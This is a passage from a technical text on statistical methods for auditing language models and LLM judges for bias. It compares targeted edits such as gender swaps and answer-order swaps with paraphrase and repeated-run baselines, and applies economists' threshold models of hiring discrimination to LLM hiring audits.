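An edit to the feature under study also changes the wording, and a language model may respond to that instead. Swapping a patient's gender in a medical question, for example, replaces several words. If the score is close to the threshold, the label may flip even when the same prompt is run twice. To attribute a shift to the feature, an auditor needs a reference distribution, the range of shifts that occur when nothing relevant has changed. It can come from repeated runs, runs under different numerical conditions, or benign edits, such as paraphrases, that should not affect the right answer.

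### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Language models usually draw each word at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get different answers. Raising the temperature, the number that divides the logits, makes the output more varied. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word. If the probability of "yes" is $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99.

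*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured this for two language-model judges, which read two answers to a question and pick the better one. It ran each judge ten times on each of 80 questions. The flip rates ranged from 2.9% to 7.6%, but the flips were concentrated in a few questions. Each judge picked the same answer all ten times on 76% to 93% of the questions, and the flip rate on the others was between 32% and 39%.

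With only a few runs per prompt, sampling noise can look like an effect of wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* by giving a judge identical prompts and labelling them as different wordings, with two runs each. The standard estimate of how much verdicts vary between wordings was 0.041, although the true value was zero. A corrected estimate, based on how often separate runs agree, was −0.005.

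Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise but can make wording matter more. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of a Qwen model from 1 to 0, variation between runs fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while variation between wordings rose from 0.011 to 0.054. For example, suppose the log-odds of "yes" are 0.5 with one wording and −0.5 with another. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "yes" 62% of the time to the first and 38% of the time to the second. At zero, it always answers "yes" to the first and never to the second.

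### The same prompt under different numerical conditions

Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same output every time. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a language model's server processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and that the hardware orders its sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits at different times.

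In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. More than 90% of one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems differed somewhere between the configurations with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. In one example, the two most likely words had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, but in another run the second word led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

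Those answers were long chains of reasoning, in which one near-tie can change everything that follows. A model that returns only a label has fewer chances to diverge. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) audited models that choose from a short list of options. They reran most of the models with the requests in a different order, which changed the batches. Of 1.19 million matched decisions, 0.52% changed, with a rate of 4.2% for the least stable model. Among the models that return a confidence, none of the 454,372 decisions with a confidence of at least 0.7 changed.

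Low precision also produces exact ties. A BF16 number has eight significant binary digits, so a logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. In the compressed-model study from the previous section, Almeida Felicio found steps of 0.0625 to 0.25, and the top two tokens tied in 0.15% to 6.21% of prediction steps, with a median of 1.16%. A tied prediction has a margin of zero, so a tiny disturbance can flip it. Most flips under the smallest perturbations involved ties. Almeida Felicio recomputed the final layer in 32-bit precision before analysing margins.

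Rounding also distorts the measured shifts. If logits move in steps of 0.125, a true shift of 0.05 may appear as 0 or 0.125. An auditor who studies small shifts should probably compute the final layer in 32 bits and run the original and edited prompts in batches of the same size.

### Paraphrases that change as many words

Repeated runs leave the text unchanged, so they can't show how strongly a model responds to rewording in general. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase of the same input. They measure the share of tokens the edit changed, then give another language model up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. If every attempt misses, they keep the closest one that changes fewer tokens than the edit did.

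The paraphrases change the same share of tokens as the edit because heavier rewording flips more answers. In a test on paraphrased medical cases, which asked whether the patient could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6% with 5% of the tokens changed to 14% with 60% changed. Comparing a heavy edit with a light paraphrase would therefore make the edit look more influential than it is.

Their first test used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, after removing questions where gender was clinically relevant. They swapped the patient's gender and measured how often the predicted answer flipped and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answer probabilities before and after the swap.

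| Model | Measure | Gender swap | Paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Flip rate | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 8 billion parameters | Jensen–Shannon | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.285 |
| 70 billion parameters | Flip rate | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |
| 70 billion parameters | Jensen–Shannon | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

Changing gender flipped 14.9% of the smaller model's answers, but paraphrasing flipped nearly as many, so this rate is not evidence of strong sensitivity to gender in particular. The larger model responded more to gender than to paraphrasing, but only by 1.4 percentage points. This evidence is fairly weak, since neither p-value would remain significant after a strict correction for the four tests in the table.

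### Re-testing published findings

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that changes of gender and style affect language models more than they affect clinicians. It contains 100 patient cases with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they need a visit, and whether they need resources such as lab tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") and adding colourful language (exclamations, "really"). Testing each edit on each question with two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change gave 120 tests.

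An edit had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase in only five tests after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests (12 in each group here). All five involved colourful language on the smaller model, where it flipped 17 percentage points more of the "manage at home" answers than the paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

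The matching worked much better for the gender edits than for the style edits. The number of tokens changed by a style edit was typically more than half the number in the original text. For edits that changed more than 20%, only 22% of the paraphrases came within tolerance. The rest changed too few tokens, which makes the baseline too easy to beat. This makes the null results more convincing and the five positive ones less so, though half of the paraphrases for colourful language reached at least 97% of their target.

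Compared with a simpler baseline, which put an irrelevant sentence about a family member before each case, both style edits now had several significant effects, probably because they changed far more text than one short sentence does. The gender edits still had none.

Effects of edits were easier to detect against repeated sampling than against paraphrases. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each original and edited prompt, and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance. They did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect against paraphrases. The change of baseline may not explain the whole drop, because the tests also differed in other ways. The sampling test used only the drawn answers and looked for any difference, whereas the paraphrase tests used other measures and required the edit to have a larger effect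 than the paraphrases on average.

They also repeated a study of racial bias in decisions about pain medication (Q-Pain) with GPT-2 Large, an old model. Five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant after correction, and in four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This is weaker evidence than the MedPerturb result because two effects can both be significant while one is much larger. The difference between them needs its own test.

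### Controls and statistical power

A method that rejects almost every published effect might be too strict. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", so the answer should change. It flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, 84 and 96 percentage points more than with paraphrases. As a negative control, they asked the same question after raising the patient's age by one year. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth, KL divergence, was barely significant (p = 0.046).

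They also used simulations to compare how well the measures detect an effect of known size. They added random noise to the models' real log-odds to represent general sensitivity, and extra noise in one group to represent the edit. Jensen–Shannon and KL divergence reliably detected moderate effects, while flip rates often did barely better than chance. When there was no effect, the tests gave false positives 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

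The simulation somewhat disadvantages flip rates because it drew each answer at random from the simulated probability, which adds sampling noise that doesn't affect the divergences. It also gave the simulated edit no consistent direction, so it doesn't test how well a signed measure would perform.

### Consistent shifts that flip almost nothing

The direction of the shift matters most in the re-analysis of DiscrimEval, the benchmark of 70 decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues built to measure discrimination. Yang and colleagues ran it on the two Llama models and compared the effects of 14 demographic changes with those of matched paraphrases. The raw shifts were large, up to +1.00 log-odds on the larger model when a scenario described a person as Black instead of white, but none of the 14 changes had a significant effect on either model.

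All five measures in the re-analysis ignore the direction of the score shift, so they don't distinguish a consistent advantage for one group from erratic shifts of the same size. The re-analysis found no evidence that demographic changes shift these models' scores more than paraphrases do, but it does not show whether those shifts are more consistent in direction. It also used different models from the original study, so it does not contradict the original result.

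Yang and colleagues tested the direction of the effect on Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 relative to a paraphrase, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The p-value was far below $10^{-20}$. But in the larger model, the share of answers that flipped was only 0.7 percentage points higher with the swap than with the paraphrase.

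Both results are correct, because the models were very confident about most biographies. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so very few biographies were within 0.5 of the threshold. If the log-odds were normally distributed around the threshold, the density formula from the previous section would predict that only 1.0% to 1.3% of the biographies have their predictions flipped. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate of the 8-billion-parameter model was no longer significant (p = 0.093), but the shift in log-odds was as clear as before.

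### Which test to use

To check whether an edit moves scores further than a benign edit does, take the difference for each input:

$$D_i = |d_i^{\text{edit}}| - |d_i^{\text{benign}}|$$

A paired t-test then checks whether the mean of $D_i$ is above zero. Pairing removes much of the variation between inputs, since some are sensitive to any change. With several classes, a divergence between the probabilities before and after each edit can replace the absolute shift.

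Yang and colleagues use the bootstrap to compare flip rates. They draw inputs at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original dataset, compute the flip rate under each edit on that sample, and take the difference. They repeat this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of differences at or below zero. Each draw has to include an input's results under both edits, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

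McNemar's test checks whether flips favour one direction. If $b$ labels change from positive to negative and $c$ change from negative to positive, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. With 80 flips one way and 20 the other, it is 36. With 52 and 48, it is only 0.16, however many inputs the dataset contains. (When there are few flips, an exact binomial test of $b$ against $c$ is better.) A significant result does not by itself implicate the edited feature, because a paraphrase can also push labels mostly one way, so it is worth running the test on the benign edit as well. The formula can also compare the two edits directly, if $b$ counts the inputs that only the targeted edit flips and $c$ those that only the benign edit flips.

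If scores are available, the regression on the edit's direction, coded as $g_i = +1$ or $-1$, gives the size of a directional effect too:

$$s_i^{\text{edit}} - s_i^{\text{benign}} = \beta g_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the variation that the direction doesn't explain. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average shift in the direction coded +1, and was about −0.5 for the biographies. For an edit that goes only one way, the mean of the signed differences does the same job.

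### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

One objection to the paraphrase baseline is that no rewording preserves meaning exactly. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a patient's "somewhat intense" ache became "fairly intense". A longer paraphrase of the same case added a closing question about whether the patient should "consider this urgent". Either change could reasonably affect a decision about care.

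If paraphrases alter the meaning, they legitimately shift the scores, and the reference distribution becomes too wide. The targeted edit then needs a larger effect to reach significance, so the test is conservative. A significant result is still good evidence, but a null result shows only that the edit's effect was indistinguishable from that of the paraphrases. With 100 patient cases or 70 scenarios, the test may also miss a modest effect.

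A confidence interval helps to separate a small effect from an inconclusive test. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested language-model judges with edits that should not change the verdict, such as adding a fake citation. They report a bias only if the whole 95% interval for the excess flips is above 5 in 100, and no bias only if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes 5 in 100, they treat the result as unclear. Of 88 combinations of model and test, 81 showed a statistically significant excess, but only 43 met the stricter standard.

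An edit can be harmful even if it flips predictions no more often than a paraphrase does. In the MedQA experiment, 14.9% of the smaller model's diagnoses changed with the patient's gender. The paraphrase result suggests the model is unreliable in general rather than especially sensitive to gender, but the affected patients would still get different diagnoses.

### Swapping the order of two answers

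For judges that compare two answers, swapping the order is an unusually clear example of a harmless edit, since it changes no words in either answer and the better one remains better. Other small changes to a judge's input can change the correct score. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) asked judges to score a system's decision that two database entries did or did not match. Reversing the displayed decision moved the score by more than 2 points out of 10 in 53% to 99% of cases, but a good judge should respond to that edit, because reversing a decision changes whether it is correct.

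*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that all the judges it tested had a strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer. The problem persisted in later small models. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), between 25.3% and 76.2% of verdicts were inconsistent when the two answers were swapped, depending on the judge.

Some of those inconsistencies would also have occurred without a swap. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the number of flips between the two identical prompts from the number of flips after the swap. The table shows five of their judges. Clef is a typed decision model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

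| Judge | Flips after order swap | Flips after repetition | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4.1% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 4.6% | 21 |
| Clef | 14% | 0.0% | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9.3% | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 1.8% | 3 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Clef flipped about equally often after a swap, but most of Haiku's flips were noise and none of Clef's were. The excess over noise was only 1 to 6 points for the five text-writing judges from 2026, so order effects have nearly disappeared from this group. It was 8 to 24 points for the eight typed decision models.

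Subtraction slightly understates the effect of the swap, because chance sometimes undoes it. Suppose the swap alone would change 20 of 100 verdicts, and chance alone would change 10. If the two act independently, chance reverses 2 of the 20 changed verdicts and changes 8 of the other 80. That leaves 26 flips, and subtracting the 10 for chance gives 16 instead of 20.

Large order effects still occur elsewhere. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tested judges of edited images, a Qwen3.5 model reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order was swapped and 10.5% when the same prompt was repeated. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that reordering the answer options flipped between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model and the topic. The 0% came from Von, a model that scores the options independently of their order.

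The order swap also provides data for McNemar's test. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts how often a judge chose the same position before and after the swap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the first position 38 times and the second 68 times, which gives a statistic of 8.5 (p = 0.004). The counts were 27 and 273 for GPT-4o-mini, and 1 and 794 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Small samples can leave the direction of a judge's preference uncertain. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.458).

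Other edits to a judge's prompt should each be compared with a harmless edit of the same kind. When Lukassen and colleagues added a note that the writer of one answer was, for example, female or a refugee, the typed decision models typically changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. A note that the writer was a software engineer changed about 4. The identity notes therefore seem to have changed verdicts mainly because they added a sentence. Lukassen and colleagues caution that such an artificial cue cannot show that the models treat these groups fairly.

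### Whether near-ties flip more often

A simple model of position bias predicts that, for a given bias, swapping the order of two answers flips the verdict only when the judge's preference between them is weak enough. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) splits the judge's signed margin into a preference $q$ for one of the answers and a bias $b$ toward the first position. The margin in favour of the first position is $b + q$ when that answer comes first and $b - q$ after the swap. When $|b| > |q|$, the judge picks the same position both times and so reverses its verdict on the answers.

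Most of the evidence suggests that less confident decisions flip more easily. In 79 of 82 comparisons between flipped and stable decisions, Mozo Quesada and colleagues found lower average confidence on the decisions that flipped when the order changed. Lukassen and colleagues pooled most of their tests of typed decision models, which included order swaps and other tests, and found that verdicts with a starting probability below 0.6 flipped 30% of the time, while those above 0.9 flipped 3% of the time. The odds of a flip roughly halved with each additional 0.1 of confidence.

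Verdicts that flip also tend to be less accurate. According to *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' verdicts matched the reference answer in 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after a swap, but only 47% to 51% of those where it flipped, about what guessing would achieve. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) cites experiments in which position bias also varied with the quality gap between the answers.

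A judge's verdict on an exact tie need not flip if the judge can declare a tie. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that saw two identical answers in both orders returned "Tie" every time. A judge that must pick one answer has to break the tie, and position is one of the few differences it can use.

Confident verdicts can flip when the cue is strong enough. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-9B two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. It almost always answered "yes" in both orders, so swapping the sentences reversed nearly all its verdicts, however clear the difference between the sentences was. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42% and flipped even confident verdicts. The rewriting may have made those answers less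 clear, in which case some of the flips were justified.

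## Estimating an effect when only decisions are visible

Some classifiers don't report a score. An employer either calls an applicant back or doesn't, and a language model behind a chat window may return only "yes" or "no". Economists who test for discrimination have worked on this problem for decades, and much of what they learned also applies to language models. A researcher can estimate the size of an effect from decisions alone, but only by varying the strength of the application and accepting some strong assumptions.

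### Matched applications

In a correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a signal (usually the name) of race, sex or another trait, then count callbacks, such as invitations to interview. An audit study does the same with trained testers who apply in person. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, count more than 80 field experiments on discrimination in job and housing markets since 2000, nearly all of which found discrimination against minorities.

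In one of the best-known studies of hiring discrimination, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious applications. The callback rate was 9.65% for applicants with distinctively white names and about 3.2 percentage points lower for those with distinctively Black names. Most jobs received four applications. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) estimates that employers discriminated by race in at least half of the jobs where they called back one, two or three of the four applicants. When an employer called back all four or none, the callbacks can't show whether it treated the names differently.

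### The threshold model

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, treats a callback as a threshold decision. The employer forms an impression of how productive the applicant would be, and calls back if it exceeds a standard. The probability of a callback is

$$P(\text{callback}) = \Phi\left(\frac{q + \gamma - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

$q$ is the quality of the résumé, $c$ is the standard, and $\gamma$ is what the employer adds or subtracts because of the applicant's group, so a penalty is negative. The spread $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of everything else that affects the decision, such as abilities the résumé doesn't mention and differences between employers. $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability (0 becomes 50%, and −1 becomes 15.9%). In the earlier terms, $q - c$ is the margin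 and $\gamma$ is the score shift.

The table shows what a penalty of 0.3 does to callbacks when the spread is 1.

| Résumé quality | Callbacks without penalty | Callbacks with penalty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the standard | 50.0% | 38.2% | 11.8 |
| 1 below the standard | 15.9% | 9.7% | 6.2 |
| 2.5 below the standard | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.4 |

The employer's penalty is the same in every row, but the gap shrinks because fewer résumés are near the callback threshold, just as flip rates fall when few inputs are near a classifier's threshold. A callback gap of 0.4 points could therefore come from a mild prejudice, or from a strong one in a study whose résumés were far too weak for the job.

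### The Heckman–Siegelman critique

Worse, Heckman and Siegelman (1993) pointed out that a gap can appear even when there is no penalty. Suppose employers treat two groups equally on average, but the spread is 1.25 for one group and 1 for the other. If the résumés are 1 below the standard, the group with the wider spread gets 21.2% callbacks and the other gets 15.9%, a gap of 5.3 points. If the résumés are 1 above the standard, the rates are 78.8% and 84.1%, a gap of the same size in the opposite direction.

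If hidden qualities vary more in one group, more of its applicants have unusually good or unusually bad ones. That helps the group when résumés are weak, because only applicants with unusually good hidden qualities meet the standard, and hurts it when résumés are strong, because only those with unusually bad ones fall short. The difference in spread can also hide a real penalty. Researchers usually can't tell the direction of the bias, because they rarely know how their résumés compare with the ones employers normally receive.

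Whether to remove this effect depends partly on how discrimination is defined. Neumark argues that the effect is an artefact of sending résumés of nearly the same quality, whereas real applicants vary widely, and that, to his knowledge, legal scholars don't treat it as discrimination. But an applicant who loses a callback because the employer is less certain about people of one race has still lost it because of race. The raw gap measures that loss for the résumés in the study, while $\gamma$ measures how much the employer marks the group down.

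### Neumark's correction

Neumark's remedy is to send résumés of different quality. Take an invented study with these callback rates:

| | Weak résumé | Strong résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Group B | 7.5% | 26.1% |

Group B does slightly better with weak résumés and worse with strong ones, so the raw gaps don't even agree on who is at a disadvantage. The correction takes four steps:

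1. Convert each rate back to standard deviations by reversing $\Phi$. This gives −1.50 and −0.50 for group A, and −1.44 and −0.64 for group B.
2. Compare how much the better résumé helped. It raised group A by 1.00 and group B by 0.80.
3. Assume that employers value the improvement equally in both groups. The smaller rise must then come from a wider spread, so group B's spread is 1.00/0.80 = 1.25 times group A's.
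4. Multiply group B's values by 1.25, which gives −1.80 and −0.80. Both are 0.30 below group A's values, so the penalty is 0.3.

With real data, Neumark fits a heteroskedastic probit model, a regression that uses many qualifications at once to estimate both the penalty and the ratio of spreads.

Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied the quality of their résumés for other reasons, so Neumark could apply the method to their data. An ordinary probit regression estimated the effect of a Black name at −3.0 percentage points. The new model estimated an overall effect of −2.4 to −2.7 points, depending on the specification, and split it into two parts. The penalty contributed −5.4 to −9.0 points. The spread was 1.15 to 1.41 times as wide for Black names as for white names, which offset 2.8 to 6.6 points of the penalty. Neumark concludes that ignoring the difference in spread had understated discrimination.

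The correction makes the estimate of the penalty's effect much less precise, with standard errors about six times those of the ordinary estimate. The ratio of spreads never differs significantly from 1. The effect sizes also need careful interpretation, because Neumark calculates them from the slope of the probability curve at one point and extends that slope over the whole penalty. A fall of 9.0 points can't be taken literally when the average callback rate is 8.0%.

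### The assumptions that matter most

The estimate depends mainly on step 3, the assumption that employers value a qualification equally in both groups. In the invented study, the same four callback rates would arise if the spreads were equal but a better résumé counted for only 80% as much in group B, with a penalty of 0.24 for applicants exactly at the standard. Discounting one group's credentials is discrimination, but the method would attribute the discount to a wider spread.

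Using several qualifications allows a partial test of the assumption. If only the spreads differ, every qualification's estimated effect should shrink by the same factor in the group with the wider spread. The Bertrand and Mullainathan data pass this test, but they would also pass if employers discounted all of one group's credentials by the same factor. In the case Neumark simulated, violating the assumption changed the size of the estimated penalty but not its sign, and didn't create a penalty where none existed.

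The model also assumes that employers apply a threshold and that the unobserved factors follow a normal distribution. Without some assumption about the distribution, decisions alone can't separate a penalty from a difference in spread. At least some of the qualifications must also affect callbacks, or there is nothing to compare.

### Ten studies re-analysed

Neumark and Rich applied the correction to the ten studies they could find with suitable data. In the six labour-market studies, all 13 ordinary estimates showed discrimination, but only six still did after the correction. In the four housing studies, all seven estimates remained significant. The table gives five of the labour-market results in percentage points of callbacks.

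| Country and group | Ordinary estimate | Corrected estimate | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Middle Eastern names | −9.5 | −10.2 | 1.03 |
| Cyprus, gay men | −41.0 | −47.6 | 1.59 |
| Canada, Pakistani names | −7.3 | −7.6 (not significant) | 0.97 |
| Belgium, Turkish names | −8.2 | +4.4 (not significant) | 0.49 |
| Malaysia, Malay compared with Chinese | −15.2 | +24.4 | 0.11 |

The seven estimates that failed did so for different reasons. For Pakistani names in Canada, the estimate hardly changed, but its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points. This loss of precision is not evidence that employers treated the applicants equally. The Belgian result casts more doubt on the original finding, since the data are clearly inconsistent with equal spreads.

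The Malaysian ratio of 0.11 implies that qualifications affected Malay applicants' callbacks about nine times as strongly as Chinese applicants', measured in standard deviations. A ratio this extreme may mean that employers valued the two groups' credentials differently, in which case the corrected estimate is wrong. Neumark and Rich suggest that the housing results are more stable because landlords care mostly about ability to pay, which an application can show fairly completely.

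A study can also avoid the threshold. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, note that callbacks reveal employers' preferences at only one point in the range of quality, and have employers rate résumés instead.

### Repeated sampling of a language model

An auditor can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, which isn't practical with an employer. If the temperature is above zero, the share of "yes" answers estimates the probability of "yes", which the auditor can convert to log-odds. For a one-word answer at a temperature of 1, this recovers the score the model computed, apart from sampling error.

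The temperature also sets the same spread for every applicant, so the Heckman–Siegelman problem doesn't arise when the auditor runs a single prompt repeatedly. It can arise if the model reasons before it answers. It can also arise if the auditor pools decisions from many different prompts, because one set of names might make the scores vary more from job to job than the other set does.

Sampling is expensive when the change is small. To compare two probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs needed for each version of the prompt is about

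$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

for a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

| Probability before and after | Log-odds shift | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.08 | 9,800 |
| 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.5 | 250 |
| 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.5 | 860 |
| 0.990 to 0.994 | 0.5 | 8,200 |

The last three rows have the same shift in log-odds, but detecting it takes more than 30 times as many runs at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.50. Testing an edit on cases with a probability near 0.50 is therefore more efficient. Twenty runs per version are enough to detect only a very large change, such as one from 30% to 70%.

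To estimate an average effect over many applicants with a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to run many different cases once each than a few cases many times. Either way, the comparison with a paraphrase is necessary.

### Tracing the response curve

An auditor can learn more by varying the strength of the case than by repeating one prompt. Suppose the auditor varies an applicant's experience from zero to ten years, samples the model's decision several times at each level, and plots the share of "yes" answers. The curve usually rises from near 0% to near 100%, and the point where it crosses 50% is the threshold in years of experience.

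The auditor then repeats the exercise with a different name. In the threshold model, the probability is 50% when $q = c - \gamma$, whatever the spread. The horizontal distance between the points where the two curves cross 50% therefore gives the penalty, even if one curve is steeper than the other. In the invented study, group A crosses at the standard and group B crosses 0.3 above it. If a year of experience is worth 0.1, applicants in group B need three extra years for the same 50% chance. The vertical gap between the curves depends on where the auditor measures it.

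The method also works at a temperature of zero, where the answer should switch from "no" to "yes" at a particular level. If it switches only once, a search that halves a ten-year range with each run locates the switch to the nearest month in about seven runs. In practice the answers may go back and forth near the threshold, so it is safer to test several levels around it.

The edits tested have to range widely enough to cross the decision threshold. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing qualifications and asking separately for scores and decisions. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score was 72.0 out of 100. It fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. The model shortlisted every version in every run, so an auditor who saw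 only decisions would have found no effect from these six relevant qualifications. The score cutoff that best matched the model's decisions across all the jobs was 53, which even the weakest version exceeded.

Scores also revealed more about which qualifications mattered. Roy and colleagues found that different required qualifications had unequal effects on scores in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, but they could detect such differences from decisions in only 15.

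Like Neumark's estimator, the horizontal distance measures a single penalty only if the name's effect is the same at every level of quality. That may not be true for language models. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model gave an underqualified résumé lower scores with a name than without one, while another gave well-qualified résumés higher scores with names. If the distance between two curves changes along their length, the auditor should report it at several points.

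### Hiring audits that record only decisions

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated the economists' design with 14 language models. Each model was given about 24,000 pairs of profiles for real job postings and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by as much as 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B).

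The two largest gaps change order after conversion to standard deviations. GPT-3.5 Turbo called back 91% of applicants, where the probability curve is fairly flat, so its gap of 2.12 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.13 standard deviations. Llama called back 42%, where the curve is steep, so its larger gap of 3.01 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.08. This conversion assumes equal spreads for the two sets of names, an assumption Heckman and Siegelman questioned. Gao and colleagues also varied education and work history between pairs, so Neumark's correction might be possible if those details affected the decisions.

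The total number of flips can also be much larger than the net number. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two names in 11.7% of pairs, but the flips split almost evenly, with 1,382 in favour of the white name and 1,421 in favour of the Black name.

### Hiring audits that also record scores

A language model doesn't necessarily base its decision on the score it gives when asked. Roy and colleagues looked for the score cutoff that best reproduced each model's decisions and found values from 53 to 73. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on shortlisted and on rejected applicants) was 98.7% for Nemotron-3-Ultra but only 78.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One model may therefore be likely to shortlist an applicant it scores at 60 while another is likely to reject one with the same score, and some models' decisions depend partly on considerations other than the score.

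Roy and colleagues tested Indian surnames and found no significant average effect of caste on scores or shortlisting, but individual scores could still differ widely. GPT-oss-120b gave the same weakened résumé 55 under one surname and 78 under another, on either side of its estimated cutoff of 73. Such examples are weak evidence of bias because the researchers picked them out afterwards from many comparisons, and others went in the opposite direction.

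Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models for a rating from 1 to 5 and, separately, for a decision. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points (0.04 standard deviations) higher than those with white names, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The callback gap was −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2) at an average callback rate of 56%.

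If the ratings followed a normal distribution and the decisions followed the ratings, a shift of 0.04 standard deviations should have changed the callback rate by about 1.6 points, well outside that interval. The rating difference may be noise. Or, since the hiring test used only 12 base profiles, few applications may have been close to the threshold. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted known disparities in a set of medical triage rankings to see what their analysis could detect. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. This check is particularly useful in an audit that reports no effect.

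Some audits find score differences that would probably not show up in decisions. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate applicants from 0 to 100 and repeated each request ten times. The average hiring score was 94.68. White men without degrees scored lowest, at 92.71, and Black women with degrees scored 3.66 points higher, the largest difference between groups. A cutoff near those Roy and colleagues estimated would let nearly everyone through. Education accounts for more than half of the difference, at 2.13 points, compared with 1.14 for race and 0.37 for gender. About 14% of the hiring scores were exactly 100, so the scale's upper limit may have compressed the differences.

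A stricter cutoff can expose differences that a lenient one hides. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), hiring rates were nearly equal across race and sex at the lowest score threshold, with some imprecise evidence of disparities at higher ones. (Those applicants also differed in their qualifications, so the authors ran a matched experiment as well.)

Some audits feed the scores into the decision. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scored ten interview answers written in either a confident or a hedged style, and the score sheet then went into a final prompt for a decision on whether to advance the candidate. Hedged answers led to rejections or reservations more often.

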